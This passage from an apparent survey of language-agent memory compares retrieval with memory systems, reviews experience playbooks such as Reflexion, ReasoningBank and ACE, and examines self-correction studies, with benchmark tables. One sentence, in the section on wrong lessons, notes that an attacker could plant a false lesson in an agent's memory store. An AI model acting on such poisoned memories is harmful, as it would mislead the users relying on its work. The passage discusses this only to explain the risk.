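Plain retrieval also led on questions about facts that had changed, where a system that updates its memories should have an advantage. With one search method and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the best version of plain retrieval answered 88.9% of these questions correctly, and the best memory system answered 79.2%. Memory systems led only on questions whose answer wasn't in the history, by 76.7% to 70.0%, a difference of two questions out of 30.

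Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, reached a similar result with a method they call RAW-RAG. It cuts the history into chunks of 256 tokens, uses dense retrieval to find the 128 closest to the question, and uses a reranker to choose 15 of those for the reader. It outscored every memory system in six of the seven combinations of benchmark and reader they tested. On LongMemEval it scored 87.53% to the 87.40% of the best memory system, a gap of less than one question out of 500, but on MemoryAgentBench, a broader set of tasks, it led by 4.5 and 5.5 points.

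Bao and colleagues also found that updates and deletions made up 4.4% of Mem0's write decisions on LoCoMo, and fewer than half of those had any effect because many were duplicates or malformed. When they turned both operations off, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. This supports the later decision to stop overwriting memories in Mem0, though a two-point gain is small given the errors in LoCoMo's reference answers.

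### Tasks that require applying a memory

Most of these benchmarks test recall, and the answers to some of their questions are easy to find by search. He et al. tried a crude search for chunks containing the two rarest words in each question. With it, Qwen3.6-27B correctly answered 46.2% of the questions in LongMemEval-S and 58.8% of those in LoCoMo.

In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests can't distinguish between memory designs. They built a simple system called BRIDGE, which divides a conversation into blocks, has a model write a note on each one, and keeps the original text too. For each question, it retrieves ten blocks using BM25 and dense search, then gives the answering model three in full and seven as notes, in chronological order. Because a model writes the notes, BRIDGE isn't strictly plain retrieval, but it never updates, links or deletes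 them. On LongMemEval-S, it scored 1.4 points below the best previously reported memory system, which is within the margin of error. On EverMemBench, which has histories of about a million tokens, it beat the best memory system by about six points.

Liu and colleagues don't conclude that BRIDGE is the better system. They argue that users rarely ask an agent questions about the past and more often ask for new work, expecting it to follow what they said before. In one scenario, a user says while discussing an outage that every public endpoint (an address where a program accepts outside requests) must limit how often people can call it. Several sessions later, the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint without mentioning the limit. The agent passes if the new endpoint includes one.

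They wrote five kinds of test, or probes, with 20 scenarios each:

- **Rule:** the user once stated a rule, and the new task falls under it.
- **Ban:** the user once ruled out a method that would be the obvious way to do the new task.
- **Style:** past code follows conventions that nobody stated, and the new code should follow them too.
- **Procedure:** the user handled several past cases with the same steps, and the agent should use those steps for a new case.
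- **Dialogue:** this works like the rule probe, but a simulated user continues for four more turns, and the agent must still follow the rule at the end.

The table gives the pass rates. LangMem and Mem0 store separate facts, and Graphiti stores facts as a graph with dates. The last column shows the results for a strong model that read the whole history.

| Probe | Mem0 | LangMem | Graphiti | BRIDGE | Whole history |
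|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 40 | 80 | 70 | 35 | 90 |
| Ban | 75 | 90 | 65 | 55 | 95 |
| Style | 46 | 47 | 76 | 81 | 95 |
| Procedure | 50 | 55 | 49 | 88 | 84 |
| Dialogue | 55 | 75 | 70 | 40 | 95 |

LangMem did best on the three probes with a stated rule or ban, and BRIDGE did best on the two with an unstated pattern. LangMem saves a rule as a separate entry, so the reader can easily notice it. But it has nothing to save when the user never states the pattern. BRIDGE's notes describe whole sessions, so they preserve the order of steps, but a rule is only one phrase among many in them.

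BRIDGE retrieved the block containing the rule in all 20 scenarios of the rule probe, so its search did not cause its failures. In 12 of the 13 failures, the reader model's input contained the rule in the user's own words. Liu and colleagues then added a model call that picks out standing instructions from the retrieved notes and puts them at the top of the prompt. In a new set of runs, this raised BRIDGE's pass rate from 52.6% to 94.7%. When the extra call wrote a general summary instead, the pass rate fell to 40.0%.

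BRIDGE passed 35% of the rule scenarios in one run and 52.6% in an identical run, so small differences in the table mean little. The researchers don't interpret gaps below about 15 points. LangMem's advantage also depends on the rest of the history. When the other sessions covered topics close to the rule, LangMem passed 42.9% of the scenarios and BRIDGE 43.8%. A model wrote all the scenarios, and the main comparison doesn't include a system that searches only raw chunks.

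Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, compared memory systems with searches of raw chats. They tested whether models could recall 1,000 user preferences and whether they acted on them. For a user with a pollen allergy, the recall question is whether she has any seasonal allergies, and the action test is a request for a spring picnic plan that doesn't mention pollen. When GPT-4o mini had the whole history in its context window, it acted on only 16.3% of the preferences it could recall. The figure was 17.2% with BM25, about 32% with one of the dense retrievers, and 54.6% with Mem0. Mem0's short list of facts evidently helped this weak model use what it found. Without any memory system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled.

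### Retained and realised value

A memory can therefore contain useful information that the reader fails to use. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, measure this by how much a memory reduces the expected loss from bad decisions:

retained value = R\*(∅) − R\*(M)

realised value = R_π(∅) − R_π(M)

M is the saved memory and ∅ is an empty memory. R\* is the lowest expected loss any permitted reader could achieve, and R_π is the expected loss of the reader π the agent uses. The value of the full original history H is R\*(∅) − R\*(H).

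The paper's example has three projects. Quince has a 1/2 chance of being finished, and Rue has an independent 1/2 chance of having a valid audit receipt. Verbena can go ahead only if Quince is finished and Rue's receipt is valid. The agent has to judge the status of all three, and the penalty for a mistake is 1/4 for Quince, 1/4 for Rue and 1/2 for Verbena.

With no history, the agent can only guess. It will be wrong half the time about Quince, half the time about Rue, and a quarter of the time about Verbena, where its best guess is "no". The expected loss is 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. The full history settles all three questions and reduces the loss to zero, so it is worth 3/8.

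Now suppose the memory system saves Quince's status but drops Rue's receipt. A good reader gets Quince right but still has to guess about Rue, which adds 1/8 to the average loss. If Quince is unfinished, Verbena can't go ahead, so the reader gets Verbena right too. If Quince is finished, Verbena depends on Rue and the reader has to guess. It is therefore wrong about Verbena a quarter of the time overall, which adds another 1/8. The total loss is 1/4, so the memory's remaining value is 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8.

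The agent's own reader may do worse. If it answers "no" for all three projects whenever any information is missing, its expected loss is 3/8 with or without the memory, so the memory's realised value is zero. If the agent kept the original record, it could look up Rue's receipt and recover the full 3/8, minus the penalty for searching.

The FreshMart note lost retained value because the $5 was no longer in the memory store. BRIDGE's failures on the rule probe lost only realised value, so better presentation could fix most of them. Lin and most of the co-authors work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS, one of the 11 systems that He and colleagues tested. MemTensor has a commercial interest in how people value memory systems, although the arithmetic in the example doesn't depend on that interest.

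### When the whole history can replace retrieval

Putting the whole history into the context window avoids bad summaries and failed searches, but the model then has to find the evidence among everything else. How well it does this varies widely, as these percentages of correct answers show.

| Benchmark | Reader | Whole history | Plain retrieval | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.2 | 78.0 | Zhou and colleagues |
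| LongMemEval-S | Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6 | 72.2 | He and colleagues |
| LongMemEval-S | Qwen3.6-27B | 68.4 | 81.4 | He and colleagues |
| LongMemEval-S | GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0 | 90.0 | He and colleagues |
| MINTEval | Qwen3.6-27B | 28.7 | 33.1 | He and colleagues |
| MINTEval | GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.7 | 34.5 | He and colleagues |
| MEME | GPT-4o mini | 29.3 | 39.3 | Bao and colleagues |
| MEME | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.2 | 43.2 | Bao and colleagues |

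On LongMemEval-S, every reader scored higher with retrieval than with the whole history, but retrieval's lead shrank from 56 points to 6. The lowest score is partly due to a 100,000-token limit, which cut off the oldest messages in longer histories. On the other two benchmarks, the stronger reader did better with the whole history.

MEME tests memory for facts that change and depend on one another, which explains much of the reversal. Suppose a user says she always joins the gym nearest her home, and later mentions that she has moved. A search for "gym" will probably find the rule but miss the move. On questions like this, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 48.2% with the whole history and 3.7% with plain retrieval. None of the memory systems scored above 10%. When Bao and colleagues gave the model only the relevant sessions, in order, it scored 82.3%, so the main obstacle was finding all the related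 facts.

Retrieving more text doesn't solve this problem by itself. On MemoryAgentBench, RAW-RAG's accuracy changed little between 5 and 60 chunks but fell by 14.6 points with 120. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) found that GPT-4o's performance rose and then fell as it received more memories.

Even at much greater lengths, giving a model the whole history can still produce more accurate answers than giving it a selection. On EverMemBench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 7.1 points higher with the full million tokens than with BRIDGE, and 13 to 20 points higher than with the published memory systems. The full history required far more input, however, since BRIDGE supplied only 5,000 to 7,000 tokens per question.

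In *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026), reading a whole LongMemEval history of about 112,000 tokens took 209 times as many tokens per question as searching and reranking the raw messages, and cost 29 times as much. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, a discount known as prompt caching. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) took this discount into account and estimated that, with a history of 100,000 tokens, a memory system that stores facts becomes cheaper than reading the whole history after about ten turns. With longer histories, it takes fewer turns.

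Waiting time also grows with the length of the history. Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Memory* that GPT-4.1 mini took about 38 seconds per question when given a whole history of about 360,000 tokens, and less than 0.1 seconds with Mem0. The advantage was smaller over a wider set of tasks, where Mem0 averaged about 2.2 seconds per question.

Mem0 has to build its store before it can answer questions. With Qwen3-32B on one GPU, it took about four hours to build stores for five histories and answer 300 questions, and it got 32.0% right. BM25 took 16 minutes, used about an eighth of the energy, and got 47.0% right. BM25 also did best in Omri and colleagues' wider comparison, but they caution that many of the tasks reward exact word matching and that BM25's lead narrowed or reversed on harder ones.

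Reading the whole history is therefore most practical when the history fits easily in the window, the reader is strong and the user has only a few questions. It is also worth the expense when an answer depends on many scattered messages. But the history eventually outgrows the window. At LongMemEval's rate of about 2,300 tokens per session, one session a day would fill a million-token window in about 14 months.

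## Can stored experience make an agent better at its tasks?

The memory tests so far mostly asked what a user had said. An agent can also keep records of how to do things, such as a reminder to check for a saved payment method before starting a checkout. An agent can recall such a record perfectly and still do worse because the advice is bad, so researchers have to compare how often it succeeds with and without the record.

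### Reflexion: explain the failure, then retry

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) give an agent several attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model reads the record of it and writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which the harness adds to the prompt for the next attempt. The harness usually keeps one to three of these explanations.

In one task in AlfWorld, the household text game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from a desk that had a lamp on it, but then looked for a lamp on another desk and failed the task. It then wrote that it should have found the lamp first, and noted which desk the lamp was on. On its second attempt, it went to that desk, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp. The note helped partly because it recorded the lamp's location, which would be no use in a different house.

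Reflexion needs a signal that an attempt has failed. In AlfWorld, the harness provided it by stopping an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With GPT-3, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts. An agent that restarted after failures but wrote no explanations of them stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished about 22 percentage points lower.

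On 100 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy with search from 39% to 51%. However, the harness used an answer key, which an agent working for a user doesn't have, to check each answer and show the agent whether it was right.

For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests. GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar benchmark. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval, so the agent often stopped too early. On 50 hard problems in Rust, another programming language, GPT-4 scored 60% in one attempt, 68% with tests and written explanations, and 52% with explanations but no tests. Without tests, the model couldn't tell when a program was correct and sometimes broke it.

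### Voyager: keep the programs that worked

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that plays Minecraft by running small programs that GPT-4 writes. When a program works, the harness saves it in a skill library with an embedding of a short description. For a new task, a model drafts a rough plan, the harness uses the plan to search the descriptions, and GPT-4 receives the five closest programs. New programs can build on saved ones.

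Voyager uses three kinds of feedback. The game reports problems such as missing planks, the program interpreter reports errors in the code, and a second GPT-4 call checks whether the agent has completed the task. The harness saves a program only if this last check succeeds. Without the check, the agent discovered 73% fewer different items.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as competing agents, but those agents differed in more than their memory. When Wang and colleagues ran Voyager without its skill library, it took an average of 29 rounds to make iron tools instead of 21, although wooden and stone tools took about as long either way.

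In another test, the agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and four unfamiliar tasks. Depending on the task, it needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds with its library of saved programs and 26 to 36 without it. Giving the library to AutoGPT, a different agent, raised its successes from none to 4 in 12 attempts. There were only three attempts per task, but these results suggest that the programs were useful beyond the situations that produced them.

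### ReasoningBank: lessons from successes and failures

*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) applies a similar idea to tasks on websites. It turns records of past tasks into general routines and adds them to the agent's prompt. According to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), these routines come from successful attempts, so the agent learns nothing from its failures.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, designed a memory that stores lessons from both successes and failures without needing the correct answers. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. In one test task, the agent had to find the date of a user's first purchase from a shop. An agent without memory looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the most recent date. A useful item for this task might have the title "Check the complete history", a description of when that matters, and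 advice to open every page of a list before answering a question about its first entry.

When a task ends, the same model that ran the agent reads the task, the agent's actions, the final state of the web page and the agent's answer, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. It then writes up to three lessons explaining why the approach worked, or what caused the failure and how to avoid it. The model is instructed not to name particular websites or queries, so that the lessons will apply elsewhere. The system adds the lessons to the store without merging or deleting any.

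For a new task, the system compares embeddings to find the most similar past task and puts that task's items into the prompt. At each step, the agent must state whether it will use each item. Because the search compares only the wording of tasks, it can miss a useful lesson from a task on another subject.

Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on 684 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, and on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Synapse, an earlier method, reuses whole records of past attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

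| Benchmark and model | No memory | Synapse | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 35.4 | not tested | 38.8 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 53.4 | not tested | 57.4 |

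In the web tests, all the memory methods stored and retrieved entries in the same way, so the differences in their results come from what they extracted. ReasoningBank also cut the average number of steps on WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9.7 to 8.3, while total token use, including tokens for judging and for writing lessons, rose by only about 4%.

Further tests used the 187 WebArena shopping tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent completed 39.0% of them without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from failures too. The gain from adding failures is six tasks, so it is much less certain than the gain from having lessons at all. Retrieving more lessons lowered the completion rate, from 49.7% with lessons from one past task to 46.0% with lessons from two and 44.4% with lessons from four.

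The judge labelled only 72.7% of attempts correctly. To measure how much its errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the judge's labels with correct ones and then flipped some of them. The agent did about equally well when 70% to 90% of the labels were correct, and best when all were. Perhaps general advice, such as using a site's filters, can be sound even if it comes from a mislabelled attempt.

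### ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet: one playbook for every task

ReasoningBank selects a few items for each task, whereas ACE (*Agentic Context Engineering*, 2025) and *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) put one playbook into the prompt for every task.

ACE builds its playbook lesson by lesson. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks using the current playbook. A model called the Reflector then reads each attempt and any feedback, and tags the lessons involved as helpful, harmful or neutral. Another model call writes new lessons, and the system appends them to the playbook. It merges near-duplicates but never deletes a lesson.

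Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites the whole playbook after each batch. A model reads the old version and the latest attempts, decides for itself which attempts succeeded, and writes a replacement that includes a count of each entry's successful uses. Rewriting can remove bad lessons, but a poor rewrite can also drop useful ones.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's procedure as one of many options and has a model develop the procedure too. Its method reached higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many attempts.

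### How much does a playbook depend on luck?

In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether these playbooks help. They ran ACE in 11 settings, each a combination of an open model, a benchmark and a type of feedback. In each setting, they built three playbooks from the same training tasks, changing little except the task order and the randomness in the model's output. They then tested the agent on separate tasks with each playbook and without one.

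The table shows scores out of 100 for six of the settings. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps, and in WebShop it finds and buys a product that matches a description. The two models are versions of Qwen with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters.

| Setting | No playbook | First playbook | Second playbook | Third playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, 27B, pass/fail feedback | 78.4 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 8.7 |
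| AppWorld, 27B, result of each test | 78.4 | 82.5 | 58.9 | 30.0 |
| AppWorld, 9B, pass/fail feedback | 19.8 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 11.5 |
| WebShop, 27B | 44.4 | 59.0 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| WebShop, 9B | 43.8 | 24.3 | 34.5 | 38.3 |
| AlfWorld, 27B | 74.9 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 77.9 |

Of the 33 playbooks across all 11 settings, 13 raised the score by more than 5 points and 14 lowered it by more than 5. Repeated tests of the same playbook differed by at most 5 points, so these changes are larger than the noise. On average, the agent scored 51.2 with an ACE playbook and 54.4 without one.

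Playbooks from Dynamic Cheatsheet did better, averaging 61.3 compared with 53.8 without a playbook, but their effects also varied. On WebShop with the 9B model, one raised the score by 13.2 points and another lowered it by 14.0. Results also depended on the benchmark. None of the ACE playbooks for AlfWorld lowered the score, while the largest drop was on AppWorld when the Reflector received only a pass or fail result for each task.

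### How a wrong lesson earns good marks

Every AppWorld task ends with the same command, which can include an answer. One ACE playbook had a rule that the agent must always include one, but many tasks expect no answer, and supplying one can make the task fail. In practice attempts, the 27B model supplied an answer on 69.0% of such tasks when the prompt contained the group of lessons with this rule, compared with 37.5% without the group. Its success rate in these attempts was 25.0% with the group and 53.9% without it.

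The Reflector had tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It only saw attempts in which the rule was available, so it couldn't compare them with attempts without it. Pass/fail feedback also didn't show it why a task had failed. When it could see which tests had failed, it wrote no such rule. Across 81 groups of lessons, the correlation between the Reflector's tags and the measured effects was only 0.21. Pham and colleagues also tried keeping only the lessons with the best tags, up to 40% of the playbook's length. The shortened playbook still did harm in three of the four settings where the first one had.

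A wrong lesson can also lead to more wrong lessons. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that agents closely follow the experiences they retrieve and that storing experiences without quality control spreads errors. An attacker could exploit this tendency by planting a false lesson.

### Measuring which lessons help

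Pham and colleagues' solution is a randomised experiment. They sort a playbook's lessons into eight blocks by topic. In each practice attempt, the harness includes or leaves out each block at random, with equal probability. The estimated effect of block j is

θⱼ = E[y | zⱼ = 1] − E[y | zⱼ = 0],

where y is the agent's score and zⱼ is 1 if the prompt contains the block and 0 if it doesn't. In other words, it is the average score with the block minus the average score without it. Because the choices are random, both groups of attempts have a similar mix of tasks and other blocks. If a block adds 10 points, but only when a second block is also present, its estimated effect is 5. The same attempts measure all eight blocks at once.

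With 684 practice attempts on AppWorld, each estimate has a standard error of at most about 4 points. That is small enough to detect the effect of the block with the answer rule, estimated at −31.8 points after adjusting for task difficulty. It is too large to detect a single lesson that changes success by one point, so the researchers test blocks.

For each of three playbooks, the method keeps the blocks with positive effects, starting with the best, up to 40% of the playbook's length. It then compares the three shortened playbooks, the three whole ones and no playbook on new practice attempts, and uses whichever scores highest. The table shows the average scores on the final test tasks.

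| What the agent's prompt contains | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | All 19 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| A whole playbook, average of three | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Only the lessons the system rated best | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| The best of three whole playbooks, or none | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| The winner of the randomised method | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

Almost all of the improvement came from growing several playbooks and testing them before use. Removing the harmful blocks added only half a point on average. Removal helped more when ACE's playbooks grew for longer and accumulated more bad lessons. Across nine such settings, the randomised method beat the best whole playbook, or no playbook where that did better, by 3.1 points.

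This testing takes a lot of computation. On ACE, the full method used about 1.16 billion tokens per setting, compared with 227 million to grow one playbook. The testing also needs practice tasks that resemble the real ones and have outcomes the harness can check. When Pham and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with a model's judgement, the lessons they selected failed on two of the AppWorld settings. ReasoningBank's lesson writing worked even with an unreliable judge, but selecting among lessons seems to need more accurate feedback.

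### Live-Evo: compare on every task

*Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests lessons while the agent is working. The agent forecasts real events, so it eventually learns every outcome. For each question, it retrieves up to five past experiences and turns them into a short guideline, then makes one forecast with the guideline and one without.

When the outcome is known, the system calculates a Brier score for each forecast:

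BS = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability the agent gave to outcome k, and yₖ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent gave the winner of a two-person race a 70% chance with the guideline and 60% without it. The scores are 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 and 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the guideline improved the score by 0.14. The system adds 0.14 to the weights of all the experiences it retrieved, which makes them more likely to be retrieved again. If the guideline had made the forecast worse, the weights would have fallen.

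Live-Evo gives all the retrieved experiences the same credit, so a misleading one can gain weight because the others were useful. Pham and colleagues avoid this by including each block independently. Live-Evo also tests a new experience on the question that produced it, so an experience can pass because it suits that one question. But Live-Evo needs no separate practice tasks and can reduce the weight of a lesson that becomes outdated.

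On Prophet Arena, a benchmark of 500 forecasting questions over ten weeks, Live-Evo improved GPT-4.1 mini's Brier score by 20.8%. Three other models improved by only 3.0% to 4.5%. On a second forecasting benchmark, FutureX, the results for four models ranged from 4.4% better to 1.3% worse. Adjusting the weights seems to matter, because GPT-4.1 mini's score on Prophet Arena was 17% worse when the weights stayed fixed.

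### Do lessons carry over to new tasks?

Ouyang and colleagues cite results on WebArena tasks that span several websites as evidence that ReasoningBank's lessons transfer, but there are only 29 such tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed four of them with ReasoningBank and three without memory. Mind2Web is a better test because 912 of its tasks involve unfamiliar kinds of websites. On these, ReasoningBank raised the share of correct steps from 31.9% to 36.6%, while Agent Workflow Memory lowered it to 30.1%. Even with ReasoningBank, the agent got every step right on only 1.6% of the tasks, compared with 1.0% without memory.

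Fang and colleagues' system extracts three kinds of tips from agents' past runs: more efficient ways to do a task, ways to recover from errors, and strategies that worked smoothly. For example, if an agent empties a shopping cart one item at a time, the system records that a single command would do it. On AppWorld tasks that the system hadn't learned from, the tips raised the share of scenarios the agent completed by up to 14.3 percentage points overall and by 28.5 points on complex tasks.

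Stored experience can help recent models too. In *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 practised in unfamiliar software and kept notes. The notes raised the number of fully completed tasks from 31 to 35 out of 82 on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, and from 33 to 34 out of 67 on a second benchmark. A model designed the practice exercises with the test task as a reference, so these results are stronger evidence that practice helps with a known task than that it helps with new ones.

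### Lessons in text or in the weights

An agent can also learn from experience through training that changes its model's weights, as in Search-R1. Adding a text lesson takes less compute, only a few model calls, and works with closed models. But the model has to process the text again each time it uses it. In Pham and colleagues' tests, using ACE's whole playbook raised the average number of tokens per task from 59,000 to 212,000. Training adds nothing to the prompt, so it can take less compute overall for a skill that an agent uses constantly.

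Stored text is also easier to undo than training. A developer can delete one line of a playbook, but the effects of training are spread across the weights and hard to locate or remove (*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, 2026). A text store also avoids the damage that further training can do to a model's existing abilities, though as the store grows, an old lesson can rank so low in searches that the agent effectively forgets it. Deleting a bad lesson does not remove other lessons the agent wrote while following it. Fang and colleagues link each tip to the attempt that produced it, which helps developers trace those later lessons.

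People can read and correct a text lesson, but not a change to the weights. But reading alone is a weak safeguard, because AppWorld's answer rule looked like sensible advice. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends changing the weights mainly for skills that are stable, frequently used and well tested. An agent could therefore keep a new lesson as text while developers measure its effect and decide whether to train the model on it.

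## Does retrieval help a model correct its own mistakes?

Without an answer key like the one Reflexion used on HotpotQA, an agent can look for mistakes by rereading its answer and revise it with no new information, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. It can also use external feedback, such as a search result or the output of a program.

### Revision without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested intrinsic self-correction with three prompts. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again with the review in its context window. They used GSM8K (school-level maths problems), CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge), and HotpotQA without search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

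| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews guided by an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

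Unaided review never raised a score. In the last column, the software compared each answer with the key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. Earlier papers, including the one on Reflexion, had reported gains from this kind of setup as self-correction. But correct answers are never revised in this setup, so the score can't fall, and it can rise even if the model doesn't understand its mistakes. For example, a model that gets 75% of a set of four-option questions right would reach 83% on average after one retry if it replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the other three options.

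Without the answer key, the model has to judge which answers need changing, and GPT-3.5 did this badly. In one problem, a man eats two yogurts a day and pays $5 for four. GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that he spends $75 in 30 days. When the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it wrote that it had made a mistake. The prompt was partly responsible because it implied that there was a problem to find. More neutral wording helped, but GPT-4 Turbo still scored slightly lower after two reviews than before them.

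Huang and colleagues found two other flaws in earlier work. First, some comparisons gave self-correction more computation than the methods it was compared with. When several copies of ChatGPT debated each GSM8K problem, producing nine responses, they scored 83.0%, but taking the most common of nine separate answers scored 88.2%. Second, some experiments began with a poor prompt. In one task, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback stage clearly asked for all of them. Revision raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt clearly asked for every concept, the share was 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after.

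The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* lists reliable external feedback and large-scale fine-tuning among the conditions under which self-correction works.

### CRITIC: search for evidence, then revise

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had a model check and revise its answers using outside tools. The model first answered the question, then used a tool to check its answer and wrote a critique that included what the tool returned. If the model found no fault, the process ended. Otherwise, it wrote a new answer based on the question, the previous answer and the critique, then checked that answer in the same way. For factual questions, the tool was a Google search that returned up to 400 characters from the top page, and the model could revise its answer up to three times.

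In one example, a model was asked who leads the fire and rescue service in Hertfordshire, England, and answered "Darryl Keen" from its weights. To check this, it first searched for the question and found a page about the service that didn't name the chief. It then searched for its own answer and found a page describing Keen as a retired chief who had served until July 2021. The model called this consistent with its answer, but added that it should check for a successor. A third search found that Alex Woodman had taken over in September 2021, and the model revised its answer to give Woodman as the current chief and Keen as the previous one. The revised answer was better, but it received an F1 score of 0.33 because the benchmark's answer key still listed only Keen.

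Gou and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. AmbigNQ is a version of Natural Questions that allows for several readings of an ambiguous question. The table shows F1 scores.

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought answer, no search | 64.3 | 79.2 | 42.8 |
| Most common of ten answers, no search | 65.4 | 81.3 | 47.0 |
| CRITIC without search | 67.3 | 79.9 | 46.1 |
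| CRITIC | 74.9 | 81.7 | 52.9 |
| ReAct | 64.8 | 69.8 | 50.2 |
| ReAct, then CRITIC | 72.2 | 81.8 | 50.0 |
| CRITIC, revising only wrong answers | 79.9 | 86.6 | 56.9 |

In the version of CRITIC without search, the model made up the evidence for its critiques. This helped a little, but taking the most common of ten answers helped more on two of the benchmarks. With search, CRITIC gained 10.6 points on AmbigNQ, 2.5 on TriviaQA and 10.1 on HotpotQA.

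### Is the gain from correcting or from searching?

CRITIC with search has information that the first answer lacked, and that information alone might explain some of its gain. ReAct, by comparison, searches before it answers. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored 50.2, which is 7.4 points above the first answer, while CRITIC gained 10.1 points. Applying CRITIC to ReAct's answers did not change the score. Most of the gain on HotpotQA therefore seems to come from the search itself.

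The results were different on the other two benchmarks. On AmbigNQ, ReAct scored about the same as the model without search, while CRITIC scored 10 points higher than either. On TriviaQA, ReAct lowered the score from 79.2 to 69.8, and adding CRITIC raised it to 81.8. Most of that 12-point rise recovers the points lost with ReAct, so it is weaker evidence for correction than it first appears. The final score is only 2.6 points above the model's score without search and half a point above the score from taking the most common of ten answers.

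CRITIC may have done better on these benchmarks because it starts with an answer the model produces without retrieval, then uses search to test it. It can also include that draft answer in its query, as FLARE does, and a query containing "Darryl Keen" finds pages that a search using only the question would miss. But CRITIC also gets extra rounds of searching and writing. Gou and colleagues didn't give ReAct the same amount of computation, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the order of the steps matters.

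The table shows how often ChatGPT was right when it judged whether each of its own answers was correct. This tests whether search helps the model recognise its mistakes, which bears more directly on whether search helps it correct them.

| How the answers are judged | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 53.2 | 86.4 | 40.9 |
| ChatGPT alone | 62.5 | 83.8 | 54.0 |
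| ChatGPT with search | 73.0 | 88.2 | 76.5 |

Unaided, ChatGPT judged whether answers were correct little better than random guessing on HotpotQA, and worse than accepting every answer on TriviaQA. Search improved its judgement on all three benchmarks, most of all on HotpotQA.

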